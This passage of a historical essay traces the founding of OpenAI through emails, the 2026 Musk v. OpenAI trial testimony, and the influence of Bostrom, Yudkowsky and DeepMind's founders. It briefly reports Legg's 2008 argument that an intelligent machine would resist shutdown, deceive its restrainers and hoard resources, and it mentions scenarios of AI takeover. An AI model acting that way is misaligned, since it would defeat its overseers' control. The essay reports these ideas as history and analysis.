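The founders' view of DeepMind worsened as they competed with it for staff. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and proposed raising their pay. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

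In February 2016 Musk told the group that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" might not pass 50% within two to three years, but would likely pass 10%. He did not define the term, though in context he seems to have meant something like general AI. He based the estimate on DeepMind's resources, and added that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Sutskever answered that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and he listed several unsolved problems.

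Three days later, during a discussion of salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That phrase is the closest the founders' emails come to describing Bostrom's singleton in the form of one dominant AI. Musk was also assuming that the race would have a winner and that the winner would rule.

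Musk had several possible sources for this fear besides Bostrom. He had held a stake in DeepMind and talked with Hassabis for years. He had also quarrelled about AI with Larry Page, whose company owned DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's testimony traced OpenAI's whole origin to an insult from Page. Hassabis had been a game designer, and PC Gamer reported that a lawyer in the case asked Microsoft's chief executive about one of Hassabis's games. None of the published emails quotes a DeepMind statement that would justify the word "philosophy".

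In April 2016, Musk explained OpenAI's purpose to a *New York Times* columnist through an aide. He wrote that the wise course was to approach AI with caution and make sure no one company or person controlled it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He was more doubtful that month in an email to Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, from whom he wanted to buy a supercomputer. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to develop safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

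### Sutskever's timeline

On 12 July 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman that within as little as four years, a single overnight experiment would use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He thought researchers would find that algorithm within another two to four years. This would put AGI as early as 2023 to 2025, at least fifteen years before the even-odds date in Bostrom's combined survey.

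Sutskever based the forecast on hardware. He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so faster chips would allow larger breakthroughs. He expected chips to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. He did not appeal to recursive self-improvement or any other argument from the books. He was also asking for money. The email lists what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, and he thought the hardware could cost less than $10 billion in total. Some of his other predictions failed, including that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

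One item on the list was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras. With enough funding, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The founders wanted the kind of lead that had frightened them when Google had it. Bostrom's account of a decisive advantage could support such a plan, because it makes the first project's character so important, but any ambitious technology company would like to own chips that its competitors cannot buy, whether or not its founders had read Bostrom.

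Nine days later Musk forwarded a news report on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined three stages: a research charity until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. Bostrom had also expected governments to take over any project they thought was close to a takeoff.

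### The "AGI dictatorship"

That summer the founders negotiated over who would own the for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable condition, an "ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". Musk called this very annoying.

In September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as new members joined the board. He was aiming for twelve members, or more likely sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

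Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted the proposed structure. On 20 September, in an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts", they told Musk that they had not seriously considered what his control would mean for the world if OpenAI succeeded, because thinking about success had seemed "so hubristic". They wrote that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but he had shown during the talks that control was extremely important to him. They said OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

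This argument makes sense only if the first AGI confers something like a decisive strategic advantage, because an ordinary company's majority shareholder can't become a dictator. Sutskever and Brockman assumed that whoever controlled the company would control the AGI and might use it to rule. Bostrom said a singleton could take the form of this kind of dictatorship.

They did not adopt his harder conclusion, that the winner may not control the machine either. The email is about which person should be in charge. It mentions AI safety only in passing, comparing their own carelessness with that of experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They also worried about concentrated power on their own side, which neither Altman nor Musk had done in 2015. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

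Musk replied to the email nine minutes later, saying that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

### Races and mergers in 2018

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman's reply contains more of the language of the risk literature than any other email by the founders. He wrote that OpenAI should put increasing effort into "the safety/control problem", because it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and should make clear that it was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". Bostrom had warned about such races, and "the control problem" is his term, although by 2018 it was common among people who worked on AI safety.

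In the same email, Brockman proposed expanding OpenAI from about 40 people in early 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with custom chips and a massive data centre. A short timeline had become part of the case for funding OpenAI. Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years", and that these people were much keener to invest than to donate.

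Musk left the board that February. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a text message from that month in which Zilis urged him to find some way to slow Hassabis down, because she thought a good future was very unlikely otherwise. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully. Later that year he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and would try to provide one through Tesla.

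Two of OpenAI's decisions in this period resemble proposals in *Superintelligence* more closely than the founding did. In March 2018 Zilis reported that Altman was designing an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm a year later, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times and assigned anything above that to the non-profit. Bostrom's windfall clause is similar. Altman may have had it in mind, but he also needed to raise billions of dollars without giving up the non-profit's claim to the rewards, and that need would also explain the cap.

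The other decision concerned collaboration. Altman sent Musk a draft charter in April 2018 with a section called "Cooperative Orientation", and Musk thought it sounded fine. In a March 2019 draft announcement of its for-profit arm, OpenAI cited the charter in promising to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even at a loss to investors, if that would prevent a race that made safety hard to prioritise. Bostrom had wanted projects to agree to collaborate before anyone knew which would lead. By the time OpenAI made its promise, Musk had told the other founders that OpenAI was heading for certain failure against Google, and the founders had told one another that the head of DeepMind might become a dictator.

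## Testimony at the 2026 Musk v. OpenAI trial

In the spring of 2026, several of the founders testified before a jury in Oakland about the decisions they had discussed in their emails at the time. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit and that Microsoft had helped them. Ruwitch reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the for-profit company and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the non-profit.

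Musk lost on 18 May. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued after the legal time limit of two to three years, according to *Live updates*, a daily log of the trial by the local television station KTVU. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was based on when he sued, it does not show whose account of 2015 the jurors believed.

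### Musk's quarrel with Page

Musk took the stand on 28 April and traced OpenAI to an argument with Larry Page of Google. According to the Indian Express, he testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk called that insane, and Page then called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species over other kinds of mind. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," Musk told the court. He said he had then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and his answer was "an open-source nonprofit".

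*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the argument began when Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously. *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’* quotes Musk as introducing his claim about the insult with "My perspective is". This wording is more careful, since Musk could testify to his own reasons for starting OpenAI but not to Altman's or Brockman's.

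The insult seems to have followed many earlier arguments. In Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*, Musk says that he and Page "would talk for many hours about AI safety" until it was clear that Page did not care enough. The Associated Press reported that he also told the court Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". In Musk's account, he feared that Google was far ahead in AI and that one of the people running it did not mind if machines replaced humanity, and each fear reinforced the other.

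Musk said he wanted a future like *Star Trek* and feared one like *Terminator*. According to Mint, he also compared AI to a very clever child whom parents can teach to be honest and to care about humanity but cannot control once grown. This resembles Bostrom's idea of motivation selection, or shaping a machine's goals, but Musk has many children and could easily have thought of the comparison himself.

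### Whether they quarrelled in 2013 or 2015

Roytburg dates the conversation to 2015 and reports Musk's testimony that his concerns about AI crystallised then. In Isaacson's account, Page made the same accusation at Musk's birthday party in 2013. The date matters because a 2013 quarrel would predate the books and essays of 2014–2015.

If they quarrelled in 2013, Musk cannot have been drawing on the published version of *Superintelligence*, which came out the following year. He tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind soon after that date, but he didn't help to found OpenAI until 2015, so something else would have to explain the two-year gap. If they quarrelled in 2015, the insult could have prompted him to help found OpenAI, but it could not have started his worry, because he had already recommended Bostrom's book and given several warnings of his own.

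Both dates could be right. According to Isaacson, the two men had argued about AI regularly since about 2012, so Page may have used the word more than once, or Musk may have merged several conversations into one. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever from Google, which happened in late 2015. A quarrel in 2013 had therefore not ended the friendship, and the two could have repeated it over the next two years. The press reports give only Musk's side.

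### Altman's and Brockman's accounts

Altman's testimony on 12 May had a different emphasis. According to KTVU, he said the founders had started OpenAI partly to keep AGI out of any single person's hands, however good that person's intentions. He was explaining his reaction in 2017, when Musk asked for control of the proposed for-profit company. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died, and that Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children.

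The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman described himself as a "nerdy kid" who grew up interested in science fiction. The coverage of his testimony contains nothing closer to an account of his reading. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also asked him about the "political goals" that Brockman and Sutskever had mentioned in 2017 when they questioned his motives. Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California. He evidently had other ambitions by then, but we cannot infer from this what he wanted in 2015.

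Brockman's account of the founding was much less dramatic than Musk's. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that when Brockman was leaving the payments company Stripe, he told Altman he was thinking about "doing an AI thing", and Altman said he was too. They later went to a dinner in Menlo Park to talk about AGI. Musk arrived an hour late, and Brockman got a ride home with Altman. In this version, two of the founders were already looking for an AI project, and Page plays no part.

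This fits poorly with Musk's sworn claim that he "came up with the idea, the name" and recruited the key people. So does the May 2015 email in which Altman proposed the laboratory to him. The two men may have discussed the idea before that email, but the surviving record does not support the claim that Musk alone came up with it.

Brockman described his motives in loftier terms, saying that his first goal had always been the mission and that the technology was bigger than any company and "about humanity as a whole". He also testified that the non-profit mission had given OpenAI a "moral high ground" over competitors such as Google DeepMind, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Because the mission was also an advantage over rivals, it is harder to separate from ordinary competition.

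Sutskever also testified, but Bloomberg's report mentions only his part in removing Altman as chief executive in 2023. The best evidence from the trial about his thinking in 2015 is a text message he sent Brockman that November, before joining OpenAI. He worried that work would become stressful with Musk around, and that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be paying for everything. The message does not show why he joined despite these doubts.

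### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained a private journal that Brockman had kept since 2010. The journal could be better evidence of motive than the emails, because he was not writing it to please Musk or anyone else. Brockman told the court that it was a stream of disorganised thoughts that sometimes contradicted one another.

The entries that drew most attention come from 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes one as "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" KTVU gives it as a statement, "Financially that would take me to 1-billion dollars", after a remark about getting away from Musk. The statement suggests that he had already worked out what one plan would bring him, rather than wondering how he might become rich, as the question suggests. Wang's *Musk v. Altman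 live updates* (2026) also has the question, so it is probably the correct version.

Brockman said that such entries expressed frustration and were not a plan. He also testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth nearly $30 billion. The entries show that he was thinking about money by 2017, but he could have started OpenAI for other reasons and become interested in it later. Entries from 2015 would be much more useful, but the press reports do not quote any.

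### Russell on being first

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2014 warning in *The Independent*, testified as an expert for Musk. According to the Associated Press, he told the court that the first company to develop AGI would gain "a very big advantage" and that its lead would keep growing. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* also quotes him describing a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety".

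Russell's first point is a milder form of Bostrom's argument about a decisive strategic advantage. He said that the leader would keep pulling away, as in Bostrom's examples of a short takeoff, but the reports do not mention him saying that it would end up ruling the world. If he is right, the founders had good reason to care whether Google got there first, but that does not establish that this was their reason, and Russell was not one of them. Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour, about $250,000 in all, although he had held similar views for many years before Musk's lawyers hired him.

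Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, came closer to showing what people inside the company had believed. He described a meeting in February 2018 at which Musk told the staff that he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere. It sounded to Achiam as if Musk wanted to build it very fast because he feared that somebody else would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam objected that a race would be unsafe. He explained that the staff did not know whether it was science fiction to imagine a "super-intelligence bootstrapping event", in which they might leave a system running overnight and find in the morning that it could crack encryption and take over the world.

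By early 2018, OpenAI's staff were taking seriously the possibility of a fast takeoff followed by a decisive advantage, and at least one of them drew Bostrom's conclusion that racing was dangerous. Achiam testified that Musk responded by calling him a "jackass". Brockman gave a similar account of the same meeting, and recalled Musk saying that there was no purpose in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Both witnesses have large stakes in OpenAI, and Achiam's is worth more than $50 million, but their accounts are consistent with the emails in which Musk worried about falling behind Google.

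### What the judge kept out

Before the trial, Musk's lawyers asked to question their expert, Russell, about the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and OpenAI opposed it. "We all could die," Molo argued. Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred Russell from discussing existential threats. On 30 April she told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", although a federal court might hold one some day. She also found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks. Later that morning, Molo asked Musk for the worst case, and Musk replied "that AI kills everyone". The judge told him not to make such statements again.

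Her reasons were sound, since the jury had to decide a case about a charity, not about human extinction. But extinction is the subject of Bostrom's and Barrat's books, so a lawyer who asked Musk where he got his fears would have invited an answer about it. Neither side had much to gain from asking, because what Musk had read would not prove or disprove a breach of trust.

The press coverage, including KTVU's log, the most detailed account, does not report any witness mentioning Bostrom, *Superintelligence* or any other book or essay about the dangers of AI. Reporters leave out a great deal, so a full transcript might contain a passing reference. The judge's limits do not fully explain the absence, because Musk had already told the jury on 28 April that AI "could also kill all of us". In the nearly two hours he had that day to explain how he became concerned, he talked about Page and about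 films.

The reported testimony also contains little about timelines. Musk told the jury in 2026 that AI would probably be as smart as any human as soon as the following year, but none of the founders seems to have testified about how near they thought AGI was when they started OpenAI.

### How much the oath is worth

Lying under oath is a crime, so witnesses have a strong reason not to invent events that a document or another person could disprove. They can embellish their motives with much less risk, since nobody can prove what Musk felt when Page insulted him. The events were also about eleven years old, and Musk had told the story before. People tend to make a story neater as they repeat it.

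Each man's account of 2015 also helped his case in 2026. Musk had to persuade the jury that OpenAI was meant to be a charity from the start, and describing it as "the opposite of Google" made openness and non-profit status its purpose. Altman had to justify keeping Musk from taking control, and a founding belief that no one person should control AGI gave him a strong reason. Both men also faced attacks on their credibility. Several of Altman's former colleagues testified that he had misled or deceived them, which he disputed. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk "never cared about AI safety", though the judge reminded jurors that lawyers' statements are not evidence.

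Documents from the time support parts of both accounts. OpenAI's founding charter of 2015, which Musk's lawyers showed to the jury, promised "open source technology for the public benefit". Yet Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit only weeks before the launch. He later founded xAI as a for-profit company, and he admitted in court that such companies, including his own, create a safety risk. This is reason to doubt that he ever thought the non-profit form essential, but he could still have been frightened of AI. Altman's preference for spreading power appears in his emails of June 2015, long before he used it in his defence.

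The two men's testimony is most credible on their shared fear of Google, because they disagreed about almost everything else in court and their emails from 2015 show the same fear.

### Whether the quarrel rules out the books

Musk testified that an insult from Page prompted him to act, but this does not rule out the influence of the books. The insult accounts for when he acted, and such a trigger usually works only on a person who is already prepared. Many people would have taken Page's remark as a provocation or a joke. It could alarm Musk because he already believed that machines might surpass people and that Google might build them. He told the court that he had held "extreme concerns" about AI for a long time.

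Reading could have contributed to those concerns in different ways, depending on when the quarrel took place. If it was in 2015, Musk had already read *Superintelligence*, and the book may have made Page's attitude seem more dangerous. If it was in 2013, the book came too late to affect his reaction, but it could have kept the worry alive or given him better arguments for it before he agreed to fund a laboratory. Hassabis could have had the same effect on him in either case. We can't tell from Musk's testimony how much the book and Hassabis each contributed.

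The insult also cannot explain why Altman and Brockman wanted to start an AI laboratory, since Page had not insulted them. Altman had described his fears about superhuman machine intelligence and recommended Bostrom's book in a post published months before he wrote to Musk. Reading is a more plausible background cause for him than for the other founders, but the lawyers who questioned him were mainly interested in whether he told the truth.

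The trial also produced slight evidence that reading *Superintelligence* was not enough to make an executive fund OpenAI. Brockman testified that Musk said he had asked Bill Gates four times to donate, and that Gates never came by the office. Gates had read the book, recommended it and shared Musk's concern. Lopatto and Lawler's coverage suggests he may have refused because Musk kept disparaging him. But he lacked Musk's quarrel with Page as a reason to fund a rival to Google.

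## Recollections, biographies and the earlier case of DeepMind

In the reported testimony from 2026, nobody named a writer on AI risk as a reason for founding OpenAI, but Altman had named one on Twitter in 2023. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about superintelligence since long before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, played a critical part in the decision and helped DeepMind raise money. Biographers have since described how DeepMind found its first investor in 2010, four years before Bostrom's book came out. In their accounts, people who worried about superintelligence helped fund the company, which meant to build it.

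### How DeepMind found its first investor

Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), traces part of the story to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 at a company run by Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who later reviewed Bostrom's book. Shane Legg credits that talk with making him take superintelligence seriously. The talk may have been hopeful rather than a warning, since Ough describes Yudkowsky as someone whose excitement about AI turned to terror. Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time, and he founded his research institute that same year as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to TIME (2023).

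Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, *The infinity machine* (2026), gives the fullest account of what followed. According to Pan's summary of the biography, also titled *The Infinity Machine* and published on a software engineer's blog, Legg took a doctorate under the theorist Marcus Hutter. Hutter had mathematically defined an ideally intelligent agent, called AIXI, which would learn any pattern that a computer could in principle calculate and then choose its actions to get the best results over time. AIXI cannot be built because it would need infinite computing power, but it gave researchers an exact definition of general intelligence that they could try to approximate.

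According to Pan, Legg's 2008 thesis ends with the warning that a sufficiently intelligent machine would resist being switched off, deceive people who tried to restrain it and gather far more resources than it needed, whatever its goal. Bostrom made much the same argument six years later. Pan is retelling a biographer's account, so the details may not match the thesis exactly. Pan also quotes a 2011 interview in which Legg, who had by then been helping to run an AGI company for about a year, called AI his "number one risk for this century".

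Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at a neuroscience unit of University College London, and the two founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in charities and local government. They needed money when most computer scientists regarded talk of AGI with scepticism or pity. A good place to look for it was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the October 2009 summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Peter Thiel, who had already donated more than $100,000 to the institute, spoke there. *Forbes* printed this before DeepMind existed, so we know without relying on anyone's memory that Thiel supported Yudkowsky's work.

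Hassabis and Legg went to the 2010 summit. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey describes the same introductions. Thiel then invested $2.25 million.

Most of these steps depended on one person meeting another. Legg heard a talk, Legg and Hassabis worked in the same building, and Yudkowsky knew Thiel, a rich investor who liked unusual ideas. Yudkowsky's writing may have mattered mainly because it brought him into Thiel's circle. Thiel had spoken at the summit before, so Hassabis and Legg might have reached him without Yudkowsky's help, but few other investors would have listened to them in 2010.

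### Three different motives

Thiel seems to have reasoned like an investor. *Book review*, an online essay about Mallaby's biography, reports that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If he had believed that the first company to build AGI might control the world, he would have had good reason to pay more. He may also have doubted that DeepMind would be the first.

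Hassabis wanted to understand the universe, and in Pan's summary he sees AGI as a tool for doing so, much as a physicist sees a particle accelerator. Mallaby compares him to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb and spoke of the pull of a "technically sweet" problem. On this account, Hassabis would have wanted to build AGI even if nobody had warned about it.

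Hassabis did share one assumption with the writers on risk. Mallaby says that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but thought a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined a group of elite scientists in a secluded research centre who would build superintelligence together, with no competitors to hurry them. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term, but Mallaby uses it here, so it doesn't show that Hassabis had read Bostrom. Altman wanted almost the reverse, a future in which many people have powerful AI, but like Hassabis he concluded that he should build it himself.

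Mallaby compares the founding of OpenAI, which spoiled Hassabis's plan, to the Fall in the Book of Genesis. He also gives Hassabis's side of the safety meeting at SpaceX that Musk had dismissed as worthless. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans there, and Hassabis believed they then used what they had heard to double-cross him.

Of the three, Legg is the best example of someone who accepted the warnings and then built the technology. He wrote about the danger two years before co-founding DeepMind, and he later led its work on AGI safety. This pattern of fearing AGI and concluding that careful people should be the ones to build it therefore existed well before Bostrom's book, and OpenAI's founders could have picked it up by example.

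### Biographers who ask the same people

Mallaby spoke to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. He also interviewed colleagues, rivals and critics, though Pan found the portrait "largely admiring". The conversations with Hassabis produced a lot of detail, but much of it is what he remembers, or wants to remember, about events ten or fifteen years earlier.

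Other biographers have relied on some of the same people. Isaacson also drew on later interviews. Both he and Mallaby place Page's "speciesist" remark at a party, but if both versions go back to Musk, they count as one recollection. Hagey's and Mallaby's accounts of the introduction to Thiel may also share a single source, though Altman mentioned Yudkowsky's help with the funding before either book appeared.

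The stories also change between tellings. Isaacson writes that Hassabis warned Musk about AI at the rocket factory, but in an earlier magazine account, Musk was already citing rogue AI as a reason to colonise Mars.

Ough found a similar problem when he asked how Bostrom's institute began. Its staff liked to tell how Bostrom won over the donor, the entrepreneur James Martin, at a university dinner. But Bostrom told Ough that there had been no single turning point and that he could no longer tell the dinners apart. Martin died in 2013, so nobody can check. A dinner, an insult at a party or an introduction at a conference is easier to remember, and makes a better story, than several years of gradually changing one's mind.

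### Altman's tweet of February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (tweet reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

The claim about DeepMind has the most support because the biographers describe the introduction to Thiel in some detail. Altman added that AGI was then "extremely outside the overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people will consider.

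Altman did not say who "many of us" were, so it is harder to check whom Yudkowsky interested in AGI. Legg fits the description. It is less certain that Altman himself does, because his February 2014 post on AI did not mention Yudkowsky, although he had come across Yudkowsky's ideas by early 2015. Readers could also become interested in AGI without fearing it, if they learned from Yudkowsky that superintelligence was possible but ignored what he said about the danger.

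The claim about OpenAI is the most important and the least well supported. Alton's *Spectator* article, *The end is nigh*, repeats it as evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, but Altman is its only source. When Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015, he gave a different reason, that somebody other than Google should build AI first. Both reasons could be true. Yudkowsky may have convinced the founders that superintelligence was possible and that it mattered who built it. Or he may have been critical only because he helped DeepMind get started, and the founders then created OpenAI to compete with it. That could be true even if none of them had read him.

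Altman may not have meant the tweet entirely as praise. Yudkowsky wanted people to stop building AGI, so saying he had accelerated it amounted to accusing him of achieving the opposite of what he intended. The newsletter Smoking Robot took the tweet as a retort. In December 2022, it wrote, Yudkowsky had "essentially pointed the finger" at Altman and others for humanity's coming destruction, and then "Altman fired back". Yet the two were on good enough terms to pose with the musician Grimes for a photograph that Altman posted the following February.

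Altman was joking at a critic's expense, so he may have exaggerated, though the claim could still be true. He also had something to gain, because Yudkowsky's criticism of OpenAI sounds weaker if Yudkowsky helped to bring the company about. The phrase "more than anyone else" deserves the least weight, because engineers and investors also accelerated AGI and nobody can measure their contributions against Yudkowsky's.

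### A reading group at Stripe

Greg Brockman also knew of Yudkowsky's circle before OpenAI existed. While working at Stripe, he had a reading group on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Some of the interest in AI that Brockman described at the trial may have come from that group.

The evidence is only suggestive, because LessWrong is mainly about how to reason well. But the site also has hundreds of articles by Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, and a group that read it for long would probably have come across some of them. Brockman's 2018 remark that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" would fit in with the writing there, though by then he could have got the idea from colleagues at OpenAI.

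The group also makes it harder to separate Bostrom's influence from Yudkowsky's. Ough notes that the two men corresponded when both belonged to the Extropians, an online community that hoped to improve human biology through technology. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that staff at Bostrom's institute helped start in 2006. If Brockman learned about superintelligence from LessWrong, he was reading an earlier version of ideas that Bostrom later put into his book.

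### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to think

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody involved could reasonably claim to have done anything else as important in their lives. If Altman's tweet is right, Yudkowsky would share some of the blame he placed on the founders.

His verdict depends heavily on his forecast, because a person who expects extinction will regard almost anything that speeds up AI as a disaster. In April 2022 he announced that his institute would change its mission to "Death With Dignity", and he put the chance of human survival at 0%. The following year TIME reported that he was slightly more hopeful and put the chance that AI would wipe everyone out at 99%. Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most of these recollections, because he condemned OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.

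Others who worried about AI risk had begun to wonder whether they had contributed to it. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that concern about AI risk had helped create both DeepMind and OpenAI and had accelerated AI in general. Berger said he had not seen people give this possibility much attention, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly bad.

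Bostrom has been less definite than Yudkowsky. In 2024, the year his institute closed, Ough asked him about the influence of the whole institute, of which *Superintelligence* was only one product. Bostrom compared it to the French Revolution, about which somebody supposedly said it was "too early to tell" whether it was good or bad. He thought reactions to the institute's work, and reactions to those reactions, made the final result very hard to know. But he was confident that the institute had helped people start thinking about these questions sooner.

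Ough himself suggested more pointedly that executives such as Altman "might be less alive to the power" of AGI if Bostrom had illustrated it less vividly. Bostrom does not say this in the interview. Altman is a poor example, since he already thought before the book came out that AGI could be hugely important. The suggestion may be truer of executives who had given the subject little thought before 2014.

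### Hoffman's warning about a race

Ben Hoffman, a writer who followed AI safety closely, made the most careful early case that the warnings had backfired. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he argued that good people trying to prevent a disaster had funded the thing most likely to cause one.

Hoffman considered what would happen if DeepMind's and OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence. DeepMind had once been so far ahead that it could have stopped to check its work if it came close to building something dangerous. With a strong competitor, it would risk falling behind if it stopped. Hoffman argued that two teams could push each other into a mistake even if both cared about safety. One team trusts itself more than its rival, so it skips some checks to finish first. The rival notices, fears that the first team will destroy the world, and switches on its own machine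 before it is sure that the machine is safe. Like Alexander, Hoffman also objected to OpenAI's publishing its results. He concluded that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been alone.

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was doing anything highly relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI's research was harmless and might be very useful. But by presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from people working on the real problem. He wrote that he would not be surprised if his opinion changed a great deal.

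Hoffman had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk. They often tried to make the best case for it, but none told him they personally thought OpenAI "as conceived" had been a good idea. Some people may still have thought so in 2015, and Hoffman may have talked mostly to people who shared his outlook. Another person from the same circles later recalled that founding such a laboratory was one option people considered, but that the most careful thinkers opposed it.

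The first of his two scenarios now looks closer to what happened. By 2023 TIME was describing OpenAI's GPT-4 as one of the most powerful and generally capable AI systems in existence. According to *Book review*, Mallaby reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Until then AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, but Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." These events fit Hoffman's prediction that competition would make careful laboratories less careful, though they concern products well short of superintelligence.

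It is less clear that OpenAI's founding caused the race. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer was not convinced, and thought Mallaby's own evidence showed Altman and Musk starting one. Hoffman's argument also assumes that DeepMind would have kept its lead and used it to be careful. But around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve if researchers made models larger and trained them on more data, so another company might have overtaken it even if OpenAI had never existed.

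### The case for safety-minded founders

People who defend DeepMind and OpenAI often argue that if somebody was going to build AGI anyway, it was better for the leaders to be people who had at least heard of the danger than a trading firm or a large technology company that had never thought about it. On this view, Yudkowsky changed who led the development of AGI without making the situation worse.

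Some evidence supports this. Legg cared about the problem before DeepMind existed, and Hoffman acknowledged that both laboratories had put resources into safety research. Hoffman mentioned Paul Christiano, a former housemate who then worked at OpenAI and whom he considered one of the most careful thinkers about AI safety. A laboratory founded only to make money might not have hired Christiano.

But safety research can also help companies build better products. Ough writes that Christiano and Jan Leike, who had both spent time at Bostrom's institute, helped create a method for training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Every major large language model now relies on this method. It was a success for alignment research, and it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

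The alternatives the defenders feared have also partly come about. DeepMind belongs to Google, and OpenAI has depended on Microsoft's money. By 2021 several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, had left. Amodei's next company, Anthropic, became another competitor.

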